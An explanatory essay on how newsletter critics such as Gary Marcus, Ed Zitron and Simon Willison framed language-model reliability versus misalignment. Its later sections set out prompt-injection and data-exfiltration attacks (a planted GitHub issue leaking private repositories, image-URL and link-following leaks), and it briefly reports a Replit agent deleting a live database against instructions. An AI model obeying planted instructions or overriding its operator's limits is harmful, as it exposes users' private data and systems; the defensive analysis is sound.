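# How independent critics and newsletters shaped views of AI reliability

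## Who the independent critics are and what reliability means

Independent critics of artificial intelligence are writers who reach the public mainly through their own blogs, newsletters and podcasts rather than through a post at an AI company or a university. Since 2022 a handful have been prominent in the public argument over language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Much of that argument is about mistakes. A system may go wrong because it does its job unevenly or because it pursues something other than what its users want, and fixing one problem may not fix the other. Most of the critics write about systems that fail at ordinary work, while safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause severe harm, worry most about a capable system with the wrong aim.

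### Four cases that do not exist

Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer on 24 November 2026, partly for neglecting clients and partly over a brief that cited four court cases an AI system had made up. The brief also misrepresented seven real cases. The city of Cleveland, the opposing party, told a federal court that four of the cited cases did not exist. The lawyer replied with 1,395 pages of case law that did not include those four. She did not confirm that she had used AI to draft the brief until the judge questioned her at a contempt hearing.

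Judges have seen many filings with AI fabrications since 2023, when a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin's public database of such rulings, *AI Hallucination Cases*, held 2,334 of them by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Charlotin doesn't think that is very many. It is hard to say whether he is right, because nobody counts the AI-assisted filings that were fine, and the failure rate can't be calculated without that number.

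An invented case is usually called a hallucination, which is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucinations to two stages of a model's development. In the first, the cause is statistical. Where nothing in the training text separates a true statement from a false one, a model that has learned to produce plausible text will produce some of each. In the second, developers tune the model to score well on the tests they use to compare models. Most of these tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns a fifth of a point on average, while an admission of doubt earns zero, so tuning a model to score well also trains it to answer with a guess instead of admitting doubt.

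Reliability is how consistently a system does a task correctly across repeated runs and changed conditions. It differs from capability, which is what the system can do at its best, however often it fails. One good brief with real citations is enough to show that a chatbot is capable of writing one, but a lawyer who files every week needs it to write sound briefs consistently.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) defines twelve mathematical measures of reliability for agents, which are language models with tools that let them send email or run code as well as write. One measure, outcome consistency, runs the same task many times and records the share of successes, p. The task then scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten on every task scores 0.64. An agent that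 always passes the same ten tasks out of twenty and always fails the other ten scores 1, while an agent with even odds on every task scores 0. An ordinary benchmark would give both of these agents 50%, but a user can plan around the first and can't predict whether the second will succeed on any given task.

Even an agent that fails every task every time scores 1 on this measure. Rabanser and colleagues intend this because they want reliability to be independent of ability, but their definition is narrower than the everyday one, which requires a system to be right as well. They also measure whether an agent copes with rephrased instructions and broken tools, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm its errors do. They exclude deliberate attacks and the alignment of a system's values.

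### Trying and failing

The most relevant definition of alignment here comes from the safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018), whose *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* calls an AI aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano's model is a human assistant doing their honest best, who may still misunderstand an instruction or miss a side effect because they don't know enough. Suppose the assistant buys apples, believing the operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts this as aligned behaviour because the assistant was trying to please. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described the stereotypical opposite, a system that wants a world with a lot of paperclips while people want to flourish.

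On this definition, four invented legal cases are not by themselves evidence of misalignment, because an assistant that was trying to help but lacked legal knowledge could also have produced them.

The distinction is clear for human assistants but much less clear for chatbots. If testing rewards a confident guess over an honest blank, as Kalai and colleagues argue, perhaps the model is "trying" to look right, which no lawyer wants from it. Christiano's essay gives a reason to doubt that inference, which is that the objective that shaped a system need not be the system's own aim. Evolution optimised humans for reproduction, but it would be wrong to say that people are motivated to have as many children as possible. Christiano also concedes that the definition is "extremely imprecise", that nobody quite knows how to apply words like "motive" to a program, and that the question may have no meaning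 for very weak systems.

An agent that acts against instructions is a harder case than a bad citation. Rabanser and colleagues list among their examples of unreliability an incident in which an AI assistant from the programming-tools company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. How Christiano's definition applies depends on whether the agent lost track of the instruction or kept track of it and went ahead anyway, which can't be determined from the deletion alone.

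### The writers

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, an emeritus professor at New York University and the founder of two AI companies, according to WGBH's *Gary Marcus*. His newsletter, *Marcus on AI*, started in about 2022 and had 524 issues at the last count in Reletter's directory entry of the same name. The newsletter's front page lists more than 123,000 subscribers.

Simon Willison is an independent programmer who helped create Django, a toolkit for building websites, and has kept a blog since 2002. His biography on *Simon Willison’s Weblog* also credits him with the term "prompt injection", for an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads. According to YesPress' *Simon Willison*, his newsletter has more than 54,000 subscribers, though the profile is unsigned and rather effusive, so the number may not be right.

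Ed Zitron writes in *About Where's Your Ed At* that he runs a public relations firm and used to be a games journalist. His newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, dates from about 2020, but he began looking into language models only in 2023. He reported 49,250 subscribers in the newsletter's *thank you*, apparently at the end of 2024. Later profiles in Wired (summarised by Chris Roush) and the Guardian (excerpted in Briefly's *Ed Zitron on big tech, backlash, boom and bust*) put the figure above 80,000. Both profiles also place his podcast, Better Offline, in the top 20 among technology shows.

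The journalist Timothy B. Lee writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, publishes very long weekly surveys of AI news and shares many of the safety researchers' fears. David Gerard and Amy Castor wrote about cryptocurrency, which they disliked, before running Pivot to AI, a site about AI's failures and the industry's finances.

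These people agree on little, but they all reach readers mainly through self-published work, and this report includes writers whose influence comes mainly from such work. Marcus is a slightly awkward fit because he had written well-known books and magazine essays before he started his newsletter, and his title of emeritus professor still lends him weight. The report includes him because he has retired from the professorship and argues with the industry in his newsletter nearly every day.

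Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are harder to classify. Both work at Princeton and co-wrote the reliability paper described above, which appeared at one of the main machine-learning conferences. They also reached a general audience through a newsletter, AI Snake Oil, and a book of the same name. Read strictly, the test excludes them, since a university employs them and their research would carry weight without the newsletter. It seems better to classify each piece of their work instead, counting their newsletter essays as independent criticism and their conference papers as academic research. Counting the papers as independent criticism would give the critics as a group credit for peer review that most of them have never been through.

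The best-known attempt to sort these writers also came from a newsletter. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Benjamin Riley (2024) responded to the journalist Casey Newton, who had split AI's sceptics into two camps, by proposing about nine groups. He puts Zitron, Gerard and Castor in a "neo-Luddite wing", which holds that the business model of generative AI is rotten and that its effect on workers is worse. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lee make up "the Princeton School", which holds that AI is useful, sometimes harmful, often oversold, and not about to kill everyone. Riley lists Willison, with a question mark, among technical sceptics who enjoy finding out what the models can't do. Willison (2024), in a post with the same title, said the label sounded right. Marcus fits several groups, so Riley gives him his own heading. The remaining groups include cognitive scientists, linguists, teachers,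 artists, and scholars of technology and oppression.

Riley says the list is partial and names economics, privacy, medicine and military uses among the missing subjects. A more important gap for the question of unreliable and misaligned systems is that the scheme has no group for safety researchers and leaves out Mowshowitz, who criticises AI companies as persistently as anyone on the list. Riley sorts people by how they feel about AI and what they think it can do, so two writers in the same group could still disagree completely about what a deleted database is evidence of.

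### What a newsletter rewards

Newsletter writers can publish an idea within hours and without anyone's approval, whereas journal papers go to reviewers and newspaper stories go through an editor. This lets them publish often. Marcus's archive for *Marcus on AI* lists twelve posts between 14 October 2026 and the middle of November, two of them headed "Breaking" and at least five about markets or company finances. Willison published 1,543 items in 2025, by the count on his blog, *Simon Willison's Weblog*, though many are short notes or links.

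Publishing quickly can let errors through, as happened when Zitron built a spreadsheet to estimate the 2025 revenue of Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. He arrived at $3.6 billion and suggested that something was off about the company's figures. Dan Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* quotes Lee, another newsletter writer, who found that the spreadsheet left out the first ten days of February, counted the first ten days of March twice, and treated two months from late August as one. With these errors fixed, the company's figures added up. An editor might well have caught the mistakes before publication. Newsletters are generally reviewed by other writers after publication, and the original readers may never see the corrections.

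Readers and sponsors fund these critics. Marcus gives every issue away and still has thousands of paying subscribers, who are presumably paying to support him. Zitron publishes free posts and sells "Premium" ones, including a guide for haters of Microsoft that takes over an hour to read. Willison's blog carries a banner from a company that sells code-review software, and in 2024 readers who gave $10 a month or more got a short monthly digest, according to ecosyste.ms' *simonw*. None of these writers needs an AI company's salary, which is a real advantage in judging whether AI companies' products work, but they do need an audience.

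In a passage quoted in Luu's essay, the security researcher Michał Zalewski argues that the surest way to gain a following is to take positions that are "crisp, strong, and leave no room for doubt", because no podcast invites a guest to say that there is some merit and also some hype. Edgier versions of the view then get more attention, and after a while the view becomes a personal brand that its owner can't easily give up. Luu adds that anger increases engagement and thinks it explains much of Zitron's appeal.

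This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Neither writer offers data, and Luu's piece is a sustained attack on Zitron. Zitron's subscriber list grew by more than 60% between the two counts, but over the same period he also had a successful podcast and long profiles in the national press. Willison seems to have built a large readership with hardly any anger, by telling programmers things they can use the same day.

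Where the incentive does operate, it probably pushes critics from claims about reliability toward claims about capability. "It doesn't work" is a claim about capability, and it spreads much more easily than a dull statement about reliability such as "It fails on one request in twelve, mostly when the wording changes". Zitron told the Guardian that language models "very clearly did not do the things that people were excited about", and that they had no path to doing them either. A single good result can refute a claim like that, but it would not refute a claim about reliability.

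## The view that language models cannot be made reliable

Gary Marcus and Ed Zitron largely agree that language models on their own will never be dependable enough for most of the work their makers have promised. Marcus argues from the way neural networks learn, and Zitron mostly from company accounts. In an interview with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, Zitron named Marcus as someone who had been "very early", but their arguments share few premises, and a reader can accept one and reject the other.

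### Why Marcus expects the errors to continue

A neural network, the kind of program behind every language model, adjusts a large set of numbers until its outputs match the examples it trains on. Marcus argues that such a program approximates the function behind the examples but never learns the function itself. He explained the difference in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview with Hoffmann for the magazine *Communications of the ACM*.

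In his 1998 example, he trained small networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns its input, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks gave correct answers for some even numbers outside the training set but failed systematically on odd numbers. A person who had seen 4 give 4 and 10 give 10 would guess the rule at once. But every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had no training examples from which to learn to output a final 1.

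Marcus concluded that networks are good at interpolation (filling in between examples) and poor at extrapolation (going beyond them). He thinks this is still true of language models and cites a paper by six Apple researchers who found that performance broke down far from the training data.

It is hard to say how far the 1998 result applies to language models. Odd numbers were clearly outside the training set in that experiment, but nobody can say in advance what lies outside the training set of a model trained on much of the public internet. Anyone can therefore explain a success by pointing to something similar in the data, and a failure by pointing to its absence. Marcus has, however, named a result that would impress him. In the "comprehension challenge" he proposed in 2014, a system watches a new film and explains why the characters acted as they did or why a line is funny. When he spoke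 to Hoffmann, he thought current AI still could not do this.

When given river-crossing puzzles, language models have proposed solutions with absurd extra crossings or items that were not in the question. Marcus attributes these errors to the models having no real representation of a man, a woman or a boat. For the same reason, he argues, nobody can tell a model "don't lie" or "don't hallucinate" and expect it to comply reliably.

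This second weakness matters for telling unreliable systems from misaligned ones. If a system lies after its operator has told it not to, a safety researcher may suspect that it is pursuing another goal. Marcus's account doesn't require another goal, because a program without a stable notion of a lie can't apply a rule against lying. If he is right, failing to follow an instruction is poor evidence about a system's aims. But anyone who assumes from the start that models don't understand their instructions will explain every failure this way, even when the system did understand.

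Marcus also argues that developers fix individual examples without fixing the type of error behind them. In 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in *Technology Review* that GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, was "a fluent spouter of bullshit" that had trouble with causal, physical, psychological and mathematical reasoning. Later models answered the published examples correctly. Marcus replied in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that the examples were presumably in the training data by then, and that none of those areas had been "remotely robustly solved".

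He is right about the method, since publishing a test question more or less spoils it. But someone can always find one more failure in a large class of problems. A new failure shows that the error rate is above zero, which nobody disputes, but not whether it has fallen from one in three to one in three thousand. To find that out, someone has to write new questions of the same kind, run them many times and count the failures.

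From these premises Marcus concludes that scaling, which means using more data, more computing power and larger models, won't produce trustworthy systems by itself. He argued this in a 2022 essay, "Deep Learning is Hitting a Wall". Those who dispute it include the blogger Scott Alexander and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In February 2025 Marcus wrote in Fortune that "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI", or artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. This is a different conclusion, because a program could fall far short of AGI and still be perfectly reliable at bookkeeping. Evidence that scaling has not produced AGI therefore doesn't establish that it can't produce reliability.

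Marcus's remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and programs of the kind that AI researchers wrote by hand before neural networks became dominant. He compares this hybrid to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's picture of a mind with a fast, reflexive system and a slow, deliberate one. He told Hoffmann that the hybrid would not be enough either, though it might get "part of the way there". He does not expect language models to disappear. In the reply to Newton, he described them as one tool among many and said that AGI will come, "just not soon".

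### Claude Code

In April 2026 Marcus took Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and editing software, as proof of his view. Its leaked source code included a 3,167-line component called print.ts, which he described in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* as largely a set of if-then rules with 486 branch points and twelve levels of nesting. Claude Code, he argued, "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." He inferred that Anthropic's engineers had found a language model too erratic for patterns that must come out right, and had gone back to classical AI.

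Marcus put it more strongly on X. On 12 May he counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code, and called the product "categorically *not* a victory for pure LLMs" (Marcus, 2026). When someone asked two weeks later why he saw AI laboratories' use of such tools as a failure, he answered that he saw it as "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for 30 years (Marcus, 2026). An earlier essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, had made the same claim about two other models.

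The line counts don't show that the rules made Claude Code better. Any large program has many if-then statements, including web browsers, which nobody calls AI. Testing the claim would require running the same rules with an older language model, then running the current model without the rules. Marcus's essay doesn't make this comparison, though he would have a strong case if the older model did nearly as well inside the same program.

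A reader who used Claude Code and shared many of Marcus's doubts suggested in a comment under the essay that the tool's symbolic parts mainly stop wrong output from reaching the user, "after very wasteful generation". That is useful, but it is a much more limited role than deliberate reasoning. Marcus conceded that the symbolic code was "a mess".

### The mathematics of 2026

A result announced a month later fits the hybrid account less well. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had settled a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946: given some number of points on a flat surface, how many pairs of them can be exactly one unit apart? For nearly 80 years mathematicians had believed that the arrangements with the most such pairs look roughly like square grids, and the model disproved this.

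In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Marcus (2026) called the result "Clearly impressive", advised scepticism, and gave most of the post to an email from the computer scientist Cal Newport. Newport explained that the model reasons by writing at great length. Mathematicians found the counterexample in the transcript and rewrote it as a conventional proof. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who reviewed the full output, thought it had helped that most people working on the problem shared Erdős's belief and had not looked hard for a counterexample. He also thought the model had persisted with approaches that a person might have dismissed.

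Newport's doubts were mostly commercial. He suspected that the model was very expensive to run, and he noted that academic mathematics is a very small market. But his main technical observation counts against Marcus. Earlier AI tools for mathematics surrounded the language model with intricate scaffolding, while this model reasoned its way to a counterexample in text without it, and people checked the result. Newport also predicted that the field would move towards smaller models with more scaffolding, which would support Marcus's view if it happened.

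Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes another case, from August, in which a model found a result before a proof checker confirmed it. An employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Claude failed, but it improved a longstanding lower bound on the share of zeros that obey the hypothesis. Anthropic reports that two of its mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the work while Claude and another colleague translated the result into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

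On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gave its length as 17.4 million lines of Lean and added two exclamation marks. The title makes fun of people who use the 2021 phrase "stochastic parrots" to dismiss language models as mimics. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the next day the organisations behind Lean and its main library declared "full confidence" in the proof.

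Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and then explained why he thought people were misreading it. Alpöge had guided the work for months. Lean is a symbolic system, and the proof relied heavily on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalised mathematics that at least hundreds of people had built over several years. The most important reason for Marcus was that a computer can verify a proof, which hardly any other field offers. He pointed out that he had predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other domains.

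Marcus also complained that the proof ran to 250,000 pages. Alpöge had made that number up as a joke, according to Landymore, and the real length is about 60,000 pages. Nobody will read a proof of that length either, so the correction barely weakens Marcus's complaint.

Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is weaker. He remembers Deep Blue as brute force that "didn't generalize to all that much else". Deep Blue could only play chess, but Claude can write software and answer ordinary questions as well as do mathematics. The only parts of Alpöge's method specific to mathematics were Lean and its library. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also spoke of a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" when Scientific American quoted him on an earlier AI result about the equations of fluid motion, but he meant that his field had reached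 a turning point.

Marcus and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about how much of the world resembles mathematics, where a program can certify an answer. Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, is quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He expects the methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Marcus would probably agree, but he is thinking of biology, business and robotics, where no program can certify an answer. Yudkowsky is thinking of AI research, where a laboratory can build a new model and test whether it is better than the old one. If that kind of test is good enough to learn from, then AI research, the field that matters most to safety researchers, is among the fields that Marcus calls exceptions.

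### What a checker adds

In July 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who works on Lean, told Fortune (2026) that language models tend to fill gaps in a long argument with plausible-sounding filler, and that they could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof. The limit on length lasted about four months. The filler is a real problem, and a checker's effect on it can be roughly estimated.

Suppose a model finds a valid proof with probability p on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and the checker rejects every invalid proof. The chance of getting at least one valid proof in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries will then succeed within 500 tries more than 99% of the time, and none of its bad proofs will get through. Without the checker, the same model is wrong 99 times in 100. So a checker can turn a capability that shows up rarely into a reliable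 system. It can't create the capability, because if p is zero then no number of attempts will help. (Real attempts are not independent, and a long proof goes through the checker piece by piece, but neither complication changes this.)

Marcus's advice has held up well. He said for decades that networks would need symbolic partners before anyone could trust them, while prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, disparaged the idea. That pairing is now routine in mathematics. His account of what networks can't do has held up much less well. He told Hoffmann that generative AI doesn't work for formal reasoning of the sort chess requires, but a Lean proof is a very pure form of formal reasoning, and no person typed the 17.4 million lines of this one. Lean could reject bad steps, but Claude and Alpöge had to find the good ones. Outsiders can't yet tell how much of that Alpöge did, so Marcus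 may still be partly right about what networks can't do.

Marcus counts any model that runs code as "neurosymbolic", on the grounds that code is symbolic. Practically every useful agent meets that definition, and no future success of an agent could count against him. His thesis is true in this loose form, but by now it is of little use to engineers. A stricter version, which could turn out false, would say that engineers must build the rules and representations into the system because a network can't learn to reason with them. The Erdős result is evidence against that version.

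Outside mathematics, the available checkers catch only some errors, so much of Marcus's skepticism still applies. A simple program could have looked up the citations in the Ohio lawyer's brief and caught the four cases that don't exist. It would have missed the brief's misrepresentations of seven real cases, because catching those requires understanding what the courts decided.

### Zitron's argument from cost

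The blogger Nick Heer, quoted in Tsai's *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (2026), finds two main themes in Zitron's enormous essays: whether AI makes economic sense and whether it is useful. Zitron tends to combine these questions, but they are easier to assess separately because only some steps in his argument depend on the models being unreliable. He set out the argument most fully in *The Subprime AI Crisis* in September 2024.

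| Step in the argument | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Models are probabilistic, so developers can reduce hallucinations but never remove them | Reliability |
| Businesses therefore can't trust models with critical work | Reliability and the cost of checking |
| Customers therefore won't pay much | Reliability, price, and whether the product does anything new |
| Building and running models costs more than customers pay | Prices and spending |
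| Investors stop covering the gap, and the industry shrinks | Spending |

Zitron asserts more than he argues that hallucinations are "impossible to resolve without new branches of mathematics", the first step in his case. Kalai and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. They traced part of the problem to tests that reward guessing, and developers can change those tests and train a model to answer "I don't know". But Zitron's case requires only that some errors remain, and some surely will.

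The weak point is the step from "makes errors" to "can't replace paid work", because an error rate alone doesn't determine whether a tool is worth buying. Suppose a task costs w when a person does it, the model costs c, checking its output costs v, and a person redoes the task whenever the check finds a fault. If the model is right a share r of the time, the average cost is c + v + (1 − r)w, which is less than w whenever r is greater than (c + v)/w. For a $50 task with a $1 model and a $10 check, the model saves money if it is right more than 22% of the time. If the check costs $45, the model has to be right more than 92% of the time, and if checking costs as much as the work, no accuracy is high enough. This calculation favors the model by assuming that the check catches every fault, and a missed fault in a hospital costs far more than $50.

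In *Subprime Intelligence*, an early essay on OpenAI's video generator Sora, Zitron argued that "Even if the costs weren't prohibitive" nobody could make a watchable film out of clips that don't match. This argument is purely about reliability, and it is a good one as long as the clips don't match, because mismatches are easy to spot and fixing one may mean starting again.

Zitron (2026) had nearly 115,000 subscribers when he published *The AI Hater's Manifesto* in August 2026. In it, he described using a language model to install an add-on for the game Minecraft. The add-on partly worked, but the model broke several things when he asked it to make sure the game controller worked with the menus. He concluded that language models can't be trusted "to do things right every time", a standard few employees would meet, and that he would never use one for anything critical. He also granted that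 they can speed up "small units of work", roughly as one would expect from the arithmetic, since small units are quick to check. He objects to the price of these gains, which he considers a miserable return on more than a trillion dollars of investment.

In the same essay, Zitron warns against giving "a mindless software tool" access to files that it may "choose to delete" in pursuit of efficiency. He is probably being sarcastic about the goal, but his wording leaves unclear whether the failure is one of reliability, as "mindless" suggests, or of alignment, as choosing to delete files in pursuit of a goal suggests.

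Zitron's best evidence in 2024 that customers won't pay was Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. According to a report he cites, customers were paying for it on between 0.1% and 1% of the 440 million eligible seats. That is very low, but Microsoft was asking $30 or more a month per seat, and some customers didn't find the product valuable, so it is hard to know how much of the reluctance was about errors. Zitron also wrote that nobody cared about "better" answers any more and that people wanted the software to do something new, which is a complaint about capability.

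Zitron, in *The Generative AI Con*, accepts that language models have uses but argues that anecdotes about people who kind of like some software don't add up to an industry. That seems fair, and revenue is better evidence. A 2026 essay of his, which cnyes' *大空頭1.5萬字長文引爭論* summarises in Chinese, gives revenue figures from what are supposed to be OpenAI's audited accounts: $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025. Sales of a product that still hallucinated more than tripled in a year, so unreliability evidently wasn't stopping customers from paying.

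The same accounts support Zitron on costs. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, or about $2.60 for every dollar it took in. Zitron also cites a net loss of $38.5 billion, but spending exceeded revenue by only about $21 billion. The rest of the loss must come from something other than running the business, so the smaller figure is better evidence for his argument. For 2024, he estimated that OpenAI spent about $4 billion on servers, $3 billion on training and $1.5 billion on staff, against revenue of perhaps $3.5 to $4.5 billion. On these estimates, OpenAI was losing one to two billion dollars even without the cost of training, which a defender could call an investment in the next product.

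These sums don't measure how reliable language models are. If the models became perfectly reliable, OpenAI would still owe the same bills, although it could presumably charge more. Cheaper chips or higher prices could also make an unreliable product profitable.

By October 2026 reliability had dropped out of the argument. *AI Had Better Work Out* (Zitron, 2026) opens its case with spending and share prices. Nine companies tied to AI make up about 46.5% of the Nasdaq 100 index, and shares account for 37.9% of American household wealth, so a fall would hurt people who have never used a chatbot. To justify the valuations, Zitron argues, these companies must spend or earn hundreds of billions of dollars, and more every quarter. He could make the same argument about railways, and investors can lose everything on a railway that runs well. A crash or a boom in AI shares is therefore weak evidence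 about whether language models work.

Marcus and Zitron don't quite agree on whether the crash has begun. On 5 November 2026, Marcus told his subscribers that the bubble "may finally have popped". Two weeks later, Zitron (2026) wrote in *Premium* that it was "yet to burst", though clearly on its way. *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, published in The Argument, dates Zitron's case for a crash to March 2024, and Luu has audited the predictions Zitron made as part of it.

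In his November essay, Zitron also concedes to AI's promoters that language models are now a dangerous tool for ordinary cybercriminals, but he denies that this weakens his thesis that AI's "ROI and capabilities have been and are overstated". He is right about return on investment, because a model can be excellent at breaking into computers and still lose money for the company that trained it. But the concession weakens his claim about capabilities more than he acknowledges, since breaking into computers is skilled work. A model can still be unreliable and do this work, because an attacker who can try a thousand targets for almost nothing, and who knows at once when an attempt succeeds, doesn't need a reliable tool. Zitron adds that none of this requires a model to be "going rogue", and he is right about crimes that people direct, because the criminal chooses the goal.

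## The view that unreliability is a security problem to design around

Because attempts are easy to repeat, an unreliable model is good enough for a criminal, but it is also risky to own, since an attacker who keeps trying will probably find whatever it gets wrong. Simon Willison has written about that problem since 2022, though he thinks much better of the technology than Marcus or Zitron does. In *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, he says that he gets "enormous value" from running coding agents with as few restrictions as possible, and that the risks of doing so deeply concern him. He thinks models are useful but occasionally wrong, and that an attacker can make an occasional error happen every time. He therefore thinks builders should limit what a model can do once someone has fooled it.

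### One stream of text

Prompt injection works because applications built on language models combine the developer's instructions with text from other sources. Willison (2025) uses a translation app as an example in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*. The developer writes an instruction to translate the following text into French, and the program appends whatever the user types. If the user types a request to drop the translation and recite a pirate poem, the model may well recite one. It receives the developer's and user's words as a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and can't reliably tell who wrote which part. Developers can't simply train the model to ignore instructions in text, since following them is what makes it useful.

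Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a much older weakness of websites. SQL is a language programs use to query databases. A poorly written website pastes what a visitor types into an SQL command, so a visitor who types SQL can change the command. Willison calls joining trusted and untrusted text in this way "the original sin of AI engineering".

Willison named prompt injection on his blog in September 2022, but he stresses that he did not discover it. Other people were already discussing the attack, and the first post in his series *Prompt injection* opens with a quote from Riley Goodside from the day before. The Economist credits "Mr Willison and others" with coining the term independently. Many people have since used the term to mean jailbreaking, which Willison considers a different problem.

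Prompt injection has a similar cause to SQL injection, but so far it has no equivalent fix. A programmer can send a database the command and the visitor's data separately, and the database will never run the data as a command. OpenAI tried something similar in July 2024 with GPT-4o mini, its first model trained to rank a developer's instructions above other text. Willison guessed in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* that this would make accidental injections rarer but that creative attackers would get around it. Days later the security researcher Johann Rehberger tried the model and concluded that "system instructions are still not a security boundary".

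Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell suggest why in a paper that Willison discussed in June 2026. They found that models infer where a passage came from largely from its style, and less from the markers that are supposed to separate the developer's text, the user's text and the model's own reasoning. When they reworded planted text to sound less like the source it was imitating, without changing its meaning to a human reader, the average attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. If this holds generally, an attacker can give planted text more authority by imitating the style of a trusted source.

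### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave a second name, the "lethal trifecta", to the combination that lets an attacker steal data. An agent is exposed if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send information out. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send them the private data.

A case from May 2025 had all three. GitHub hosts public and private software projects and offers a connector that lets a language model work with them. Anyone can file an "issue", which is a bug report or a request, against a public project. The security company Invariant Labs filed one in a test project, asking for the project's author to get more recognition. The agent that handled the request looked through the author's private projects, one of which held plans for a move to South America, and described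 them in a proposed change that anyone could read.

Removing any one of the agent's three abilities would have prevented the leak. Without access to the private projects, it would have had nothing to reveal. If it had read only issues from trusted colleagues, it would never have received the request, and if it could not publish, the descriptions would have stayed with the user. Each restriction works even if the model follows every planted instruction, which is why Willison trusts this approach more than any improvement in the model.

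This reasoning is standard in software security. Willison later learned of a similar rule in the guidelines for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. The rule, in place since 2019, is that programmers should combine no more than two of these three things: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

The GitHub agent reported that it had "successfully addressed" the request. The leak looks like a mistake rather than misalignment under Christiano's definition. Like the assistant who bought apples, the agent was trying to follow what it took to be its instructions, but it was wrong about who had given them. The planted issue is usually still there to read, which makes prompt injection easier to diagnose than the deletion of the Replit database, though an owner who saw only the leak might think the agent had turned against them.

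Willison considers the channel for sending data out the easiest part to remove, though it takes many forms. For example, displaying an image from the web sends a request to whoever hosts it, and the image's address can carry stolen text. By February 2025 he had written about leaks of private data from fourteen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of these leaks promptly by closing the channel.

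Willison's preferred defence, closing the channels through which data can leak, also fails sometimes because people make mistakes. Salesforce let its agent load images only from approved web domains, but the registration of one had expired, so researchers bought it and received the data. In July 2026 Willison described a hole in Claude's web tool, which could not visit addresses that Claude made up but could follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site that got Claude to spell out a user's name, home city and employer by following one link per letter. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links. A hole in a fixed rule can be closed permanently, though, while a filter that misses one attack in a hundred will keep missing some.

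In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, which restricts the network requests that ChatGPT can make. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode removes some functionality and suits people at higher risk. Willison thought it looked "really good" because the restriction doesn't rely on another AI system that an attacker could also fool. He also took its existence to imply that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect robustly against a determined attacker.

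The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that can delete files or move money can do harm without leaking anything, and exposure to malicious instructions may be enough to cause it. In July 2026 Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Microsoft's Copilot alter a new document and copy the instructions into it, so that they could spread again. For these cases Willison endorses a stricter principle from a paper on design patterns for agents: once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger any consequential action. Under this rule, an assistant that had read a stranger's email couldn't let the email determine what to send or delete. That would be safe, but it would rule out much of what people want from an assistant.

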